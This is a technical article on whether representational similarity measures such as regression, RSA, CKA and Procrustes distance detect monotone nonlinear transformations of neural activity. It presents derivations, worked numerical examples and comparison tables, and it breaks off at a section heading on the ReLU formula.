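# Can Representational Similarity Measures Detect Nonlinear Monotone Transformations?

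## What the measures compare, and where a monotone transformation can enter

Representational similarity measures score how similar two systems' internal responses to the same set of stimuli are. The systems can be two artificial neural networks, two brains, or a network and a brain. The responses can be the firing of recorded neurons, the signal in each voxel (a small cube of tissue in a brain scan), or the outputs of the artificial neurons in one layer of a network. Here, "unit" means a recorded neuron, a voxel or an artificial neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty such measures, including linear predictivity, representational similarity analysis (RSA), centered kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance.

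Researchers draw large conclusions from these scores. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main uses. Neuroscientists compare networks with brain recordings to infer which network best captures a perceptual process, and compare people with monkeys to establish that a brain region carries a common code in both. Machine-learning researchers test whether vision models have learned human-like representations.

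Every similarity measure is designed to ignore some differences, such as the order in which neurons are numbered. It is less clear whether a measure should ignore monotone transformations. A monotone function preserves order, and a strictly monotone one always gives a larger output for a larger input, so it can be undone without losing information. Artificial networks contain monotone functions by construction. Each unit sums its inputs and passes the sum through an activation function, often the rectifier, which is monotone but not strictly so because it replaces all negative sums with zero. Recording methods can also add monotone distortions when the signal saturates at high activity. Two representations may therefore differ only by a monotone function. How a similarity score responds to that difference, and what we can conclude from the score, depends on what it compares.

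### The representation matrix

All the measures start from a representation matrix, a table of activity with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. Here is a made-up example with three stimuli and two units.

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 4 | 4 |
| House | 8 | 1 |
| Chair | 8 | 4 |

Suppose a second system has the same two units, but the experimenter listed them in the opposite order. The correlation between the two columns headed "Unit 1" is then −0.5, although the systems are identical. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the basic obstacle, because the stimuli match across systems but the neurons have no direct correspondence, even when both systems have the same number. Usually the numbers differ too. In one well-known comparison, from *Performance-optimized hierarchical models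 predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014), the network layer had 1,250 outputs and the monkey recordings came from 168 sites. One system may also use many units to carry what another carries in one.

A measure can deal with this by searching for the best correspondence between the columns, as linear predictivity and Procrustes distance do, or by comparing relations among the rows, as RSA and CKA do.

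### Four measures

In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are the representation matrices of two systems for the same stimuli, with each column's mean subtracted. $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

**Linear predictivity** is the share of variance in one system's units that a linear regression from the other system's units explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert Y - XB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}$$

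The weights $B$ are fitted on one set of stimuli and the score is computed on another. Yamins and colleagues used this standard regression method to measure how well a vision network predicts the responses of single sites in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the highest area of the visual pathway for objects. For each site, they fitted a weighted sum of network outputs to the site's responses to sample images, then tested its predictions on new images. The top layer of their best network explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median site.

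**RSA** replaces each system's activity with a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), the table of distances between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli, and correlates the two tables:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}(D_X, D_Y), \qquad D_X(i,j) = \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$$

Here $x_i$ is the row for stimulus $i$, and the correlation is computed over all pairs of stimuli, each counted once. In the example, the distance between house and chair is 3, between face and chair 4, and between face and house 5. Swapping the columns does not change these distances. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced the method to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models without first matching model units to recording channels. The correlation can be Pearson's, which uses the distances themselves, or Spearman's, which uses only their ranks.

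**CKA** compares the two systems' tables of inner products between stimuli. Its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The numerator sums the squared inner products between every column of one matrix and every column of the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that this sum equals the inner product of the two stimulus-by-stimulus tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, so comparing features gives the same number as comparing relations between stimuli. They brought CKA to neural networks to identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting weights, which earlier indexes had failed to do.

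**Procrustes distance** is the mismatch left over after the best possible rotation, reflections included:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert X - YQ\rVert_F$$

with $X$ and $Y$ first scaled to unit size. The alignment problem is a classical one. Williams and colleagues built a family of distances on it because RSA, CKA and regression scores are not proper metrics. Regression gives a different answer when the two systems trade places, and the other two can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that two things each close to a third must be fairly close to each other. Clustering and nearest-neighbour methods rely on that rule.

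### What each measure disregards

A measure $m$ is invariant to a transformation $T$ if $m(T(X), Y) = m(X, Y)$ for every pair of representations $X$ and $Y$. The equality must be exact, so a measure's score may barely change under a transformation to which the measure is not invariant.

The table compares the measures on seven transformations. RSA here uses Euclidean distance, as in the formula above. "Shift" adds a constant to each unit, and the constant can differ between units. The last two columns involve nonlinear functions. The final column covers any change to a representation that turns every distance $d$ into $g(d)$, where $g$ is strictly monotone.

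| Measure | Shift | Uniform scaling | Permutation of units | Rotation | Any invertible linear map | Unit-wise monotone function | Monotone function of the distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity, source changed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Linear predictivity, target changed | yes | yes | yes | yes, if variance is pooled over units | no | no | no |
| RSA, Spearman | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
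| RSA, Pearson | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Published tables differ from this one in a few cells because they define some measures differently. Klabunde and colleagues mark RSA as changing under rotation because they use the original recipe, in which the dissimilarity of two patterns is one minus their correlation across units. That correlation depends on the average over units, which a rotation changes. Under a shift, the correlation does not change only if every unit receives the same constant. They describe Procrustes distance without the preliminary centring and scaling, so their version is not invariant to shifts or scaling.

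Regression has two rows because it has a direction, predicting a target from a source. Replacing the source $X$ with $XA$, for an invertible matrix $A$, changes the fitted weights from $B$ to $A^{-1}B$ but leaves the predictions the same. Stretching one target unit, however, gives it a larger share of the variance to be explained, which moves the score towards how well the source predicts that unit. Kornblith and colleagues therefore describe regression as invariant to linear maps of the source only. Klabunde and colleagues list no invariances for it, because they require a measure to stay the same when both sides change. A median over target units, as in the monkey study, is invariant to even fewer transformations, because rotating the target mixes well-predicted units with badly predicted ones.

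Invariance has a drawback even on the source side. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure invariant to all invertible linear maps gives the same score to every representation with as many linearly independent unit columns as stimuli. The small table above is nearly such a case. Once centred, its two columns span every pattern that three centred numbers can form, so a regression fitted and scored on those three stimuli would predict any unit with an $R^2$ of 1. Testing on new stimuli shows that such a fit does not generalise, and penalising the weights helps prevent it. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, note that linear models predicting large recordings from large networks need both plenty of data and strong prior constraints on the weights.

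The usual constraint, a ridge penalty, adds $\lambda\lVert B\rVert_F^2$ to the error that the regression minimises, and it weakens the invariance. If one source unit's activity is divided by ten, the same prediction needs a weight ten times as large, which the penalty discourages. Rotations don't change the total squared weight, so the invariance to them remains. Klabunde and colleagues report the same pattern for GULP, a distance that compares the ridge regressions two representations support. GULP has full linear invariance only when the penalty is zero. The invariance of the penalised regressions common in neuroscience is therefore between that of the top row of the table and that of the row for CKA.

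Every entry in the unit-wise column is "no", since none of the four measures above allows a separate nonlinear function for each unit. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) treat similarity as relative to the family of maps allowed between the systems. They fitted maps between 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained vision networks, first allowing only rotations, then rotations with uniform scaling, then any linear map with a shift. Each wider family explained more variance in every pair. In fully connected networks, CKA and RSA scores closely followed the fit by rotation and scaling, with $R^2$ values of 0.94 and 0.91. Their theory extends to nonlinear families, under which representations that looked distinct may be equivalent, but the experiment tested only linear ones.

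### Three places for a monotone function

A monotone function can act on the activity of each unit. Writing $x_{ij}$ for the response of unit $j$ to stimulus $i$, the distorted copy is

$$y_{ij} = f_j(x_{ij})$$

A monotone transformation relates a layer's pre-activation (the summed input of each unit) to its post-activation (the output), and a neuron's true firing rate to a recording that saturates. The stimuli keep the same order in each column of the transformed copy, except for ties.

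It can also act on the entries of the RDM, after the distances exist: $D_Y(i,j) = g(D_X(i,j))$. Individual units then play no part.

Or it can act on each unit after a linear mixing of units:

$$y_{ij} = f_j\Big(\sum_k x_{ik}w_{kj} + b_j\Big)$$

One layer of a network relates to the next in this way. The same is roughly true of thousands of neurons and a voxel that pools their activity and then saturates. Mixing units can change the order of the stimuli, which a monotone function applied to each unit separately would preserve. For example, a new unit that adds unit 1 to twice unit 2 has values of 12 for the face, 10 for the house and 16 for the chair. Unit 1 ranks the face below the house, and unit 2 does not distinguish the face from the chair, so no monotone function of either unit alone could produce these values. A search for one-to-one matches between units would find none, even though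 undoing $f_j$ would leave a linear relation.

Of the three cases, Spearman RSA is exactly invariant only to a monotone function of the distances. It ranks distances rather than unit values, so the invariance does not extend to monotone functions applied to individual units. Such a function keeps the order of a unit's values but not necessarily the order of the gaps between them, and the distances depend on those gaps.

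Taking base-2 logarithms of the values in the example table shows the difference. The logarithm is strictly monotone and compresses high values more than low ones, much as a saturating recording would.

| Stimulus | Unit 1, logarithm | Unit 2, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 2 | 2 |
| House | 3 | 0 |
| Chair | 3 | 2 |

Before the transformation, house and chair were the closest pair, at a distance of 3, compared with 4 for face and chair. Afterwards, face and chair are the closest, at 1, compared with 2 for house and chair. Face and house remain furthest apart. The Spearman correlation between the old and new distances is 0.5. Applying the logarithm to the distances 3, 4 and 5 instead would have preserved their order and kept the correlation at 1. The change is drastic in this example with three stimuli. In larger populations the order of the distances often changes far less, but it is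 still not invariant.

The confusion comes from reputable sources. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, which accompanies a widely available software package, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend rank correlation because recording channels such as functional MRI may reflect neuronal activity nonlinearly. They prefer to assume that a model predicts "merely the rank order of the dissimilarities". Teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, *MVPA 8*, make rank correlation the default for a similar reason, that ratios between distances are meaningful only if the scanner's blood-oxygen signal is linear. Dropping the assumption of proportional distances is sensible when the channel is nonlinear, but the nonlinearity acts on each voxel before the distances are computed and can reorder them, as the logarithm did. Schütt and colleagues make the narrower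 claim that rank correlation removes the assumption of a linear relationship between RDMs. They treat averaging and distortion during measurement as a separate problem that may call for an explicit model of the measurement.

### Two errors and three tests

Whether a score should fall when a monotone function is applied to each unit depends on where the function comes from. A function introduced by a saturating scanner carries no information about the brain, and if it lowers the score, the right model may rank below a wrong one. An activation function, however, is part of the network's computation.

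Kornblith and colleagues discuss how the next layer's weights can compensate for an invertible linear map of a layer's activity. Suppose the next layer computes $\sigma(XW + \beta)$, where $\sigma$ is its activation function. If $X$ becomes $XA$ and $W$ becomes $A^{-1}W$, the output is unchanged. (They still reject full linear invariance, partly because training by gradient descent depends on the scale of different directions in the activity.) In general, the weights cannot compensate in this way for a nonlinear function applied to each unit, because they can only form weighted sums, and the function would have to be undone before the sum is taken. So even a strictly monotone function, which destroys no information, can change what the next layer is able to read out.

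A measure can therefore err by ignoring a real difference or by reporting one that does not matter. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found both errors using the language model BERT. They deleted the principal components of its last layer (the directions along which activity varies), starting with the smallest, until each measure reported a larger difference from the original layer than it did between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. CKA reached that point only after 97% of the components were gone, when the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier reading the layer had dropped from 80% to 63%. Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%. A weighted form of canonical correlation analysis, an older method that looks for maximally correlated combinations of units, responded sooner,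 but it exaggerated the differences between seeds. It placed the seventh layers of two differently seeded networks further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network.

For monotone distortions, it helps to put three separate tests to a measure.

A measure is *sensitive* to monotone distortion if its score falls when one representation is a monotone distortion of the other. Ding and colleagues reserve the word for responses to changes that affect what a network can do. Here it doesn't imply such an effect, and the fall in score may be useful or unwanted depending on where the monotone function came from.

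In the three-stimulus example, the score does not show that a monotone distortion was the cause, because a linear change can produce the same score. If unit 1 responds at a quarter of its original strength and the rest of the table is unchanged, the distances become 1 for face and chair, 3 for house and chair, and about 3.2 for face and house. These distances have the same order as those in the logarithmic copy, so their Spearman correlation with the original is also 0.5.

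The ranking test is whether the distorted copy $f(X)$ still scores as more similar to $X$ than a representation $Z$ that really is different. For a similarity score $s$, this means $s(X, f(X)) > s(X, Z)$. For Procrustes distance, the inequality is reversed. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers often use similarity scores only to decide whether A is more like B than like C. For that use, a drop in score caused by a monotone function does no harm as long as the order of the candidates stays the same.

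## A population and its rectified copy, scored by regression, CKA and Procrustes

We can calculate exactly how far a monotone distortion lowers these scores for one simple population. Its units are independent, and each unit's activity across the stimuli follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The copy passes every unit through a rectifier (ReLU), which is monotone but not strictly monotone, because it sets a unit's activity to zero for every stimulus that put it below zero, about half of them.

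Suppose also that there are enough stimuli for averages over them to equal their expected values. With fewer stimuli, the scores change, sometimes a lot, as discussed later.

### One unit

Write $z$ for a unit's original activity and $r$ for its rectified activity. Because $z$ has mean zero, the covariance of the two is the average of their product. That product is $z^2$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Over the whole curve $z^2$ averages 1, and the positive side supplies half of that, so the covariance is 1/2. The average of $r^2$ is 1/2 for the same reason. Subtracting the square of the mean of $r$, which is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, gives the variance, and the correlation follows:

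$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2\pi} \approx 0.341, \qquad \rho = \frac{1/2}{\sqrt{0.341}} \approx 0.856$$

The squared correlation is 0.73, so a straight line through the data misses 27% of the variance. ReLU can be written as $r = z/2 + |z|/2$, and a linear fit captures only the first term. It misses the second because $|z|$ has the same value for $z$ and $-z$ and is therefore uncorrelated with $z$.

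### The whole population

Regressing one unit of the copy on all the original units gives a weight of 1/2 to its counterpart and zero to the others, which carry no information about it. The $R^2$ is 0.73. Predicting an original unit from the copy needs a weight of about 1.47 on its counterpart, but the $R^2$ is the same because, with one useful predictor, it equals the squared correlation in either direction.

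For CKA, let there be $p$ units and $n$ stimuli. The matrix $Y^\top X$ has $n/2$ in each diagonal position and zeros elsewhere, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{p\,(n/2)^2}{(n\sqrt{p})\,(0.341\,n\sqrt{p})} = \frac{0.25}{0.341} \approx 0.73$$

The number of units cancels, so a larger population would not help.

Procrustes distance needs one more step. Kornblith and colleagues build the best rotation from the singular vectors of $X^\top Y$, which pair up directions in the two populations. The singular values measure how strongly the populations covary along each pair, and their sum gives the quality of the fit. With both matrices scaled to unit size, the squared distance is $2 - 2s$, where

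$$s = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}$$

and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026), which compares representations of the same scientific articles, uses $s$ as a similarity score and its arccosine as an angle. In the rectified example, every unit already lines up with its counterpart and no rotation improves the fit. The similarity is 0.856, the angle about 31 degrees and the distance 0.54, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.41.

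The Procrustes similarity is higher than the CKA only because, in this example, it is the square root of the same number. CKA adds up squared singular values, while Procrustes adds up the singular values without squaring them. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows that Procrustes distance is essentially identical to normalised Bures similarity, a measure from quantum information theory whose formula resembles CKA's but whose geometry differs. A CKA of 0.73 in one study and a Procrustes similarity of 0.86 in another may therefore correspond to the same degree of mismatch.

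### Curvature and lost information

Replacing ReLU with the strictly increasing function $\exp(\sigma x)$ rules out ReLU's loss of information as the explanation for the drop, because taking logarithms and dividing by $\sigma$ recovers the original activity exactly. Here $\sigma$ sets how much of the exponential curve the activity covers.

For normally distributed activity with variance 1, the covariance between a unit and its distorted copy equals the average slope of the distorting function. ReLU has a slope of 0 half the time and 1 half the time, which gives the 1/2 found above. The exponential has an average slope of $\sigma e^{\sigma^2/2}$, and the variance of the copy is $e^{\sigma^2}(e^{\sigma^2}-1)$. Hence

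$$R^2 = \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sigma^2}{e^{\sigma^2}-1}$$

and the Procrustes similarity is again the square root.

| $\sigma$ | Regression $R^2$ and CKA | Procrustes similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 20° |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 40° |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 74° |

At $\sigma = 2$, a stimulus two standard deviations above the mean produces about 55 times the response of an average one. A few extreme stimuli then make up most of the variance, and a straight line cannot follow them and fit the rest as well. (In practice the measured $R^2$ would usually be above 0.07. The expected value depends heavily on stimuli more than four standard deviations above the mean, about one in 30,000, and most experiments would contain none.)

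Rounding, by contrast, discards information but keeps the scores high. If the copy rounds each unit's activity to the nearest whole number, almost every stimulus gets one of seven values, and the unit no longer separates stimuli that share a value. Rounding is monotone, though not strictly, and it loses far more information than the exponential. But the rounded activity stays close to a straight-line function of the original, with an added error variance of about 1/12, so the $R^2$ and the CKA are both 0.92. At $\sigma = 0.77$ the exponential gives 0.73, the same as ReLU, even though only the exponential can be undone.

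So the drop depends on how much the function bends over the range of activity that the stimuli produce. *From Alexnet to Transformers* (2023), which proposes a score for how nonlinear each activation function is, makes the same point about ReLU and its range of inputs. If the original activity has a mean of 1 instead of 0, ReLU changes only 16% of the values and the $R^2$ rises to 0.94. With a mean of −1, it sets 84% of them to zero and the $R^2$ falls to 0.37. A different set of stimuli could therefore change a layer's score against its own rectified output, even if the network stays the same.

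Standardising each unit to unit variance, a common preprocessing step, does not help in any of these cases because a linear operation cannot remove the bend.

### The direction of the regression

The two regressions agreed at 0.73 only because the units were independent. Suppose instead that they come in pairs with opposite signs, so that for every unit with activity $z$ another has activity $-z$. After rectification, the first unit keeps the positive half of the signal and the second keeps the negative half. Subtracting one from the other restores the original:

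$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$$

A linear regression can do this subtraction, so the rectified population predicts the original perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1. Predicting the rectified population from the original still gives an $R^2$ of 0.73, because no weighted sum of $z$ and $-z$ can produce $|z|$, the part of the rectified signal that the linear fit was missing. When activity is normally distributed, even strong correlations among the original units do not help a linear regression predict their rectified copies.

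Yamins and Nayebi note in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) that the identity also holds for softplus, $\log(1+e^t)$, a smooth and strictly increasing relative of ReLU. The identity therefore does not depend on ReLU's sharp corner, but it does not hold for every monotone function. With the exponential, opposite pairs raise the $R^2$ for recovering the original from 0.58 to 0.85 at $\sigma = 1$, and only from 0.07 to 0.15 at $\sigma = 2$. The exponential is thus harder to undo linearly than ReLU, even though the exponential is invertible and ReLU loses half of each unit's range.

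Almudévar and Ortega describe this kind of asymmetry in terms of usable information, the information that a restricted family of predictors can extract. The total information between two representations is the same in both directions, but the linearly usable information may differ. Their example is a network layer, which maps its input to its output but discards information, so a map from output back to input is likely to fail. With opposite pairs and only linear maps allowed, the easy direction is instead from the ReLU output back to its input.

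CKA and Procrustes distance are both symmetric. For the paired population, the Procrustes similarity stays at 0.856, but the CKA rises to 0.94. Within each pair, the rectified activity varies along two directions, the difference of the two units (proportional to $z$) and their sum (proportional to $|z|$). The first carries 73% of the variance and the second 27%. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA weights directions by the variance they carry in each representation. Its normalisation squares those variances, so the smaller direction, which has no counterpart in the original, contributes little to the score. A CKA of 0.94 alone would not show that prediction is perfect one way and clearly imperfect the other. Running both regressions would show this, in trained networks as well as in this example.

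### Too many units, too few stimuli

All the numbers so far are for unlimited stimuli. Real comparisons often have more units than stimuli, in which case an unrestricted linear map can make any two representations match.

The theorem of Kornblith and colleagues, mentioned earlier, makes this precise. Suppose a measure gives the same score after any invertible linear map of its first argument, and let $X$ and $Y$ be two representations with $n$ stimuli and $p \geq n$ units, whose $n$ rows are linearly independent. Then the measure gives $X$ and $Y$ the same score against any third representation $Z$. The proof takes a few lines:

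1. Add $p-n$ further rows to $X$, chosen to make a square invertible matrix $X'$. Do the same for $Y$ to obtain $Y'$.
2. Let $A = X'^{-1}Y'$. This matrix is invertible, and $X'A = Y'$.
3. The first $n$ rows of that equation give $XA = Y$, so an invertible linear map turns $X$ into $Y$.
4. By the assumed invariance, $s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z)$.

The proof holds whatever $X$ and $Y$ contain, so the original population, its rectified copy and a table of random numbers would all get the same score. For an unpenalized regression scored on the stimuli used to fit it, that score is an $R^2$ of 1, as in the three-stimulus table.

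Overfitting inflates the score well before this limit. With 500 units and 1,000 stimuli, the regression from the original population to its rectified copy has an $R^2$ of about 0.87 on the stimuli used for fitting, because the 500 weights also fit chance patterns in the $|z|$ term. On new stimuli, where those patterns are absent, the $R^2$ is about 0.47, below the true value of 0.73. Held-out testing therefore removes the false perfect score but can make a monotone distortion look more severe than it is.

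Mutual information, which measures the total statistical dependence between two variables, is unchanged by any invertible function, linear or not, so strictly monotone distortions such as the exponential would not affect it. Kornblith and colleagues reject it for comparing representations. In a fully invertible network, the mutual information between any two layers equals all the information in the input, so it is the same for every pair of layers.

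CKA and Procrustes distance allow only rotations and uniform scaling, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Small samples still make populations look more similar under both measures. With $n$ samples from two unrelated populations of $p$ independent normal units each, the expected CKA is roughly $p/(n+p)$ when it should be zero. For the original population and its rectified copy, it is roughly $(0.73n+p)/(n+p)$.

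| Units | Stimuli | CKA, unrelated populations | CKA, rectified copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | unlimited | 0 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

With 100 stimuli, two populations with nothing in common score higher than the rectified copy does with unlimited data. Most of the inflation comes from each stimulus's inner product with itself, which is large in every representation. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* uses a correction that replaces the numerator $S = \lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2$ with

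$$S - \frac{n}{n-2}\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2\lVert y_i\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert X\rVert_F^2\,\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}{(n-1)(n-2)}$$

and corrects the two terms in the denominator in the same way. For unrelated populations, the corrected numerator averages zero. The final ratio need not be exactly unbiased, but it removes most of the problem. What remains for the rectified copy is close to 0.73, the effect of the distortion itself.

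### Inequalities between the scores

In these examples, CKA sometimes equals the regression $R^2$ and sometimes falls between the two regression scores, while the Procrustes similarity can be higher or lower than CKA. The scores can differ only within limits, some of which Yamins and Nayebi derive.

Their argument starts from a CKA near one. If each system's table of inner products has unit size, the squared distance between the two tables is $2(1-\mathrm{CKA})$, so a high CKA means that the tables nearly coincide. A standard matrix inequality then shows that the activity patterns themselves nearly coincide after a rotation and one overall scaling. Linear regression can choose that same scaled rotation or something better, so its error cannot be larger. With some rearrangement, the result is

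$$1 - R^2 \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2r}{D}}\;\sqrt{1-\mathrm{CKA}}$$

Here $R^2$ is the value for the best possible linear fit, with no penalty or sampling error. $D$ is the effective number of dimensions in the target, which equals the number of units if they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The rank $r$ is the number of independent directions in which the two tables differ after rescaling, and is at most the total number of units in the two systems. If the ranks stay fixed and no direction has a variance close to zero, the bound improves, and the regression error shrinks in proportion to $1-\mathrm{CKA}$.

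For the rectified population, $r$ is $2p$ and $D$ is $p$, so the bound becomes $1-R^2 \leq 2\sqrt{1-\mathrm{CKA}}$. At the actual CKA of 0.73, the right-hand side is 1.03, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is useful only when CKA is very near one, since CKA would have to reach 0.98 to guarantee even the $R^2$ of 0.73 that the regression achieves.

If two populations have Procrustes similarity $s$, the best scaled rotation of one explains a share $s^2$ of the variance in the other. A scaled rotation is a linear map, so the best linear regression explains at least $s^2$, whichever population is the predictor. For independent units and their rectified copy, the Procrustes similarity is 0.856 and regression explains exactly the minimum, $0.856^2 = 0.73$.

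A high regression score does not guarantee a high CKA. Yamins and Nayebi prove this with two uncorrelated features of equal variance. One network has $M$ identical units for the first feature and one unit for the second, and the other network has the reverse. Each network predicts the other perfectly, and if the outgoing weights are divided among the duplicates, both compute the same output. But the CKA is $2M/(M^2+1)$, which is 0.20 for $M = 10$ and approaches zero as $M$ grows.

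Procrustes and CKA are more closely tied to each other. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) derives upper and lower bounds on Procrustes distance from the distance between the two tables of inner products, so a perfect match on one implies a perfect match on the other. When the match is imperfect, the two scores can differ widely. If one of 100 independent units of equal variance is made to respond five times as strongly, the Procrustes similarity with the original is still 0.93, but the CKA drops to 0.46 because that unit now dominates the sum of squares. Regression is still perfect in both directions. A low CKA can therefore result from a change in the strength of one unit, without any nonlinearity.

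### Sensitivity, attribution and ranking

All three measures are sensitive to monotone distortion, except regression when the source population can undo the distortion linearly, as the opposite pairs do. Attributing the scores to monotone distortion is harder because, with unlimited stimuli, several other changes to the original population of independent units give some or all of the same scores.

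| How the copy differs from the original | $R^2$, original predicts copy | $R^2$, copy predicts original | CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU on every unit | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Rotation that mixes the units, then ReLU | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Independent noise with standard deviation 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 27% of units replaced by unrelated ones | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
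| 27% of units missing | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The first three rows have identical scores. In the second, no unit of the copy is a monotone function of any single original unit, unless the rotation only reorders the units or flips their signs. The scores still match because rotating independent standard normal units produces another set of independent standard normal units. The third row replaces the nonlinearity with noise that has the same variance, relative to the linear signal, as the $|z|$ term that ReLU adds. Averaging over repeated presentations of each stimulus would distinguish this case from the first, since it would reduce the noise but leave the effect of ReLU at 0.73. That requires more data, and the four scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

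Missing and replaced units are easier to recognise with several measures. A difference between the two regressions, or a Procrustes similarity equal to the CKA instead of its square root, would count against a simple rectification of independent units. These signs depend on the idealised population, though, because opposite pairs also make the two regressions differ, and real units are neither independent nor equally variable. A reader given only a score of 0.73 cannot tell whether the recording has a harmless distortion or a quarter of the features are wrong.

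Whether the rectified copy passes the ranking test depends on the competitor and the measure. Suppose the competitor shares 80% of its units with the original and the rest are unrelated. Its regression $R^2$ in both directions, its CKA and its Procrustes similarity are all 0.80. The rectified copy scores 0.73 on regression and CKA, so it ranks below the competitor, even though a fifth of the competitor's units are unrelated to the original. It ranks above the competitor on Procrustes, with a score of 0.86. The measures disagree on the ranking whenever the competitor shares between 73% and 86% of its units with the original.

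Stronger curvature makes the failure worse. The exponential copy with $\sigma = 2$ keeps all the information in the original, yet a competitor that shares only a tenth of the original's units outranks it under regression and CKA. To outrank it under Procrustes, the competitor would need to share more than 27% of the units. Spearman RSA, which uses only the order of the distances, needs a separate calculation.

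## The same kind of copy scored by RSA

The logarithm example showed that applying a monotone function to each unit can reorder the distances and so lower Spearman RSA. This can happen even with a single unit. Suppose the unit responds 0, 1 and 3 to stimuli A, B and C. The distance is 1 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 3 between A and C. Taking the square root of each response gives 0, 1 and 1.73, and the distances become 1, 0.73 and 1.73. B is now closer to C than to A, and the Spearman correlation between the two RDMs is 0.5.

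A lower value is impossible with one unit and three stimuli, because a strictly monotone function always keeps the lowest and highest responses furthest apart, but it is possible with three units.

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 16 | 4 | 3 |

The distances are 5.00 between A and B, 4.47 between A and C, and 3.61 between B and C. Taking the square root of each activation changes them to 0.80, 0.87 and 0.98. This reverses their order, so the Spearman correlation is −1, even though each unit's activations keep the stimuli in the same order. Unit 1 has high activations, where the square root is nearly flat, so it loses most of its influence on the distances. Unit 3 has low activations and loses little.

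In a large population, these effects can average out so well that the order of the distances doesn't change at all.

### Many units reading one stimulus space

Suppose each stimulus $i$ is described by a vector $a_i$ of $d$ features, for instance the features that one layer of a network passes to the next. For now, all these vectors have length one. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the features, with weights drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The copy applies a function $f$ to each sum.

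Take two stimuli and look at their responses $u$ and $v$ across the units. Because the weights are normal and the inputs have length one, $u$ and $v$ are standard normal variables. Their correlation $\rho$ is the inner product of the two stimulus vectors, which here is the cosine of the angle between them. With very many units, the average product of the two transformed responses settles at

$$\kappa(\rho) = \mathbb{E}[f(u)f(v)]$$

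and the squared distance between the two stimuli, divided by the number of units, is

$$2(1-\rho)\ \text{ before the function,} \qquad 2\big(\kappa(1)-\kappa(\rho)\big)\ \text{ after it.}$$

Both distances depend only on $\rho$. If $\kappa$ increases with $\rho$, the pairwise distances have the same order in the copy as in the original, so Spearman RSA is exactly one.

A result from 1958 called Price's theorem gives the slope of $\kappa$:

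$$\kappa'(\rho) = \mathbb{E}[f'(u)f'(v)]$$

For a strictly increasing $f$, the slope $f'$ is never negative, and there is some chance that $u$ and $v$ both fall where it is positive. The expected product of the two slopes is therefore positive for every $\rho$ between −1 and 1. Voigtlaender (2017), in *A general version of Price's theorem*, gives a rigorous proof that also covers functions with corners and jumps, so the argument extends to some functions that are monotone but not strictly so. For ReLU, $\kappa'(\rho)$ is the probability that $u$ and $v$ are both positive. Even a step function, which reduces each unit to "on" or "off", has a rising $\kappa$ and keeps all the distances in order.

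In the three-unit example, the square root shrank some differences more than others because each unit worked in its own range. With random weights, any two pairs of stimuli separated by the same angle cover the same mixture of high and low ranges across the population, so the function changes their distances equally. Applying a monotone function to the activity therefore changes the distances by a monotone function too, which is the only kind of change that Spearman RSA cannot detect.

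### The formula for ReLU

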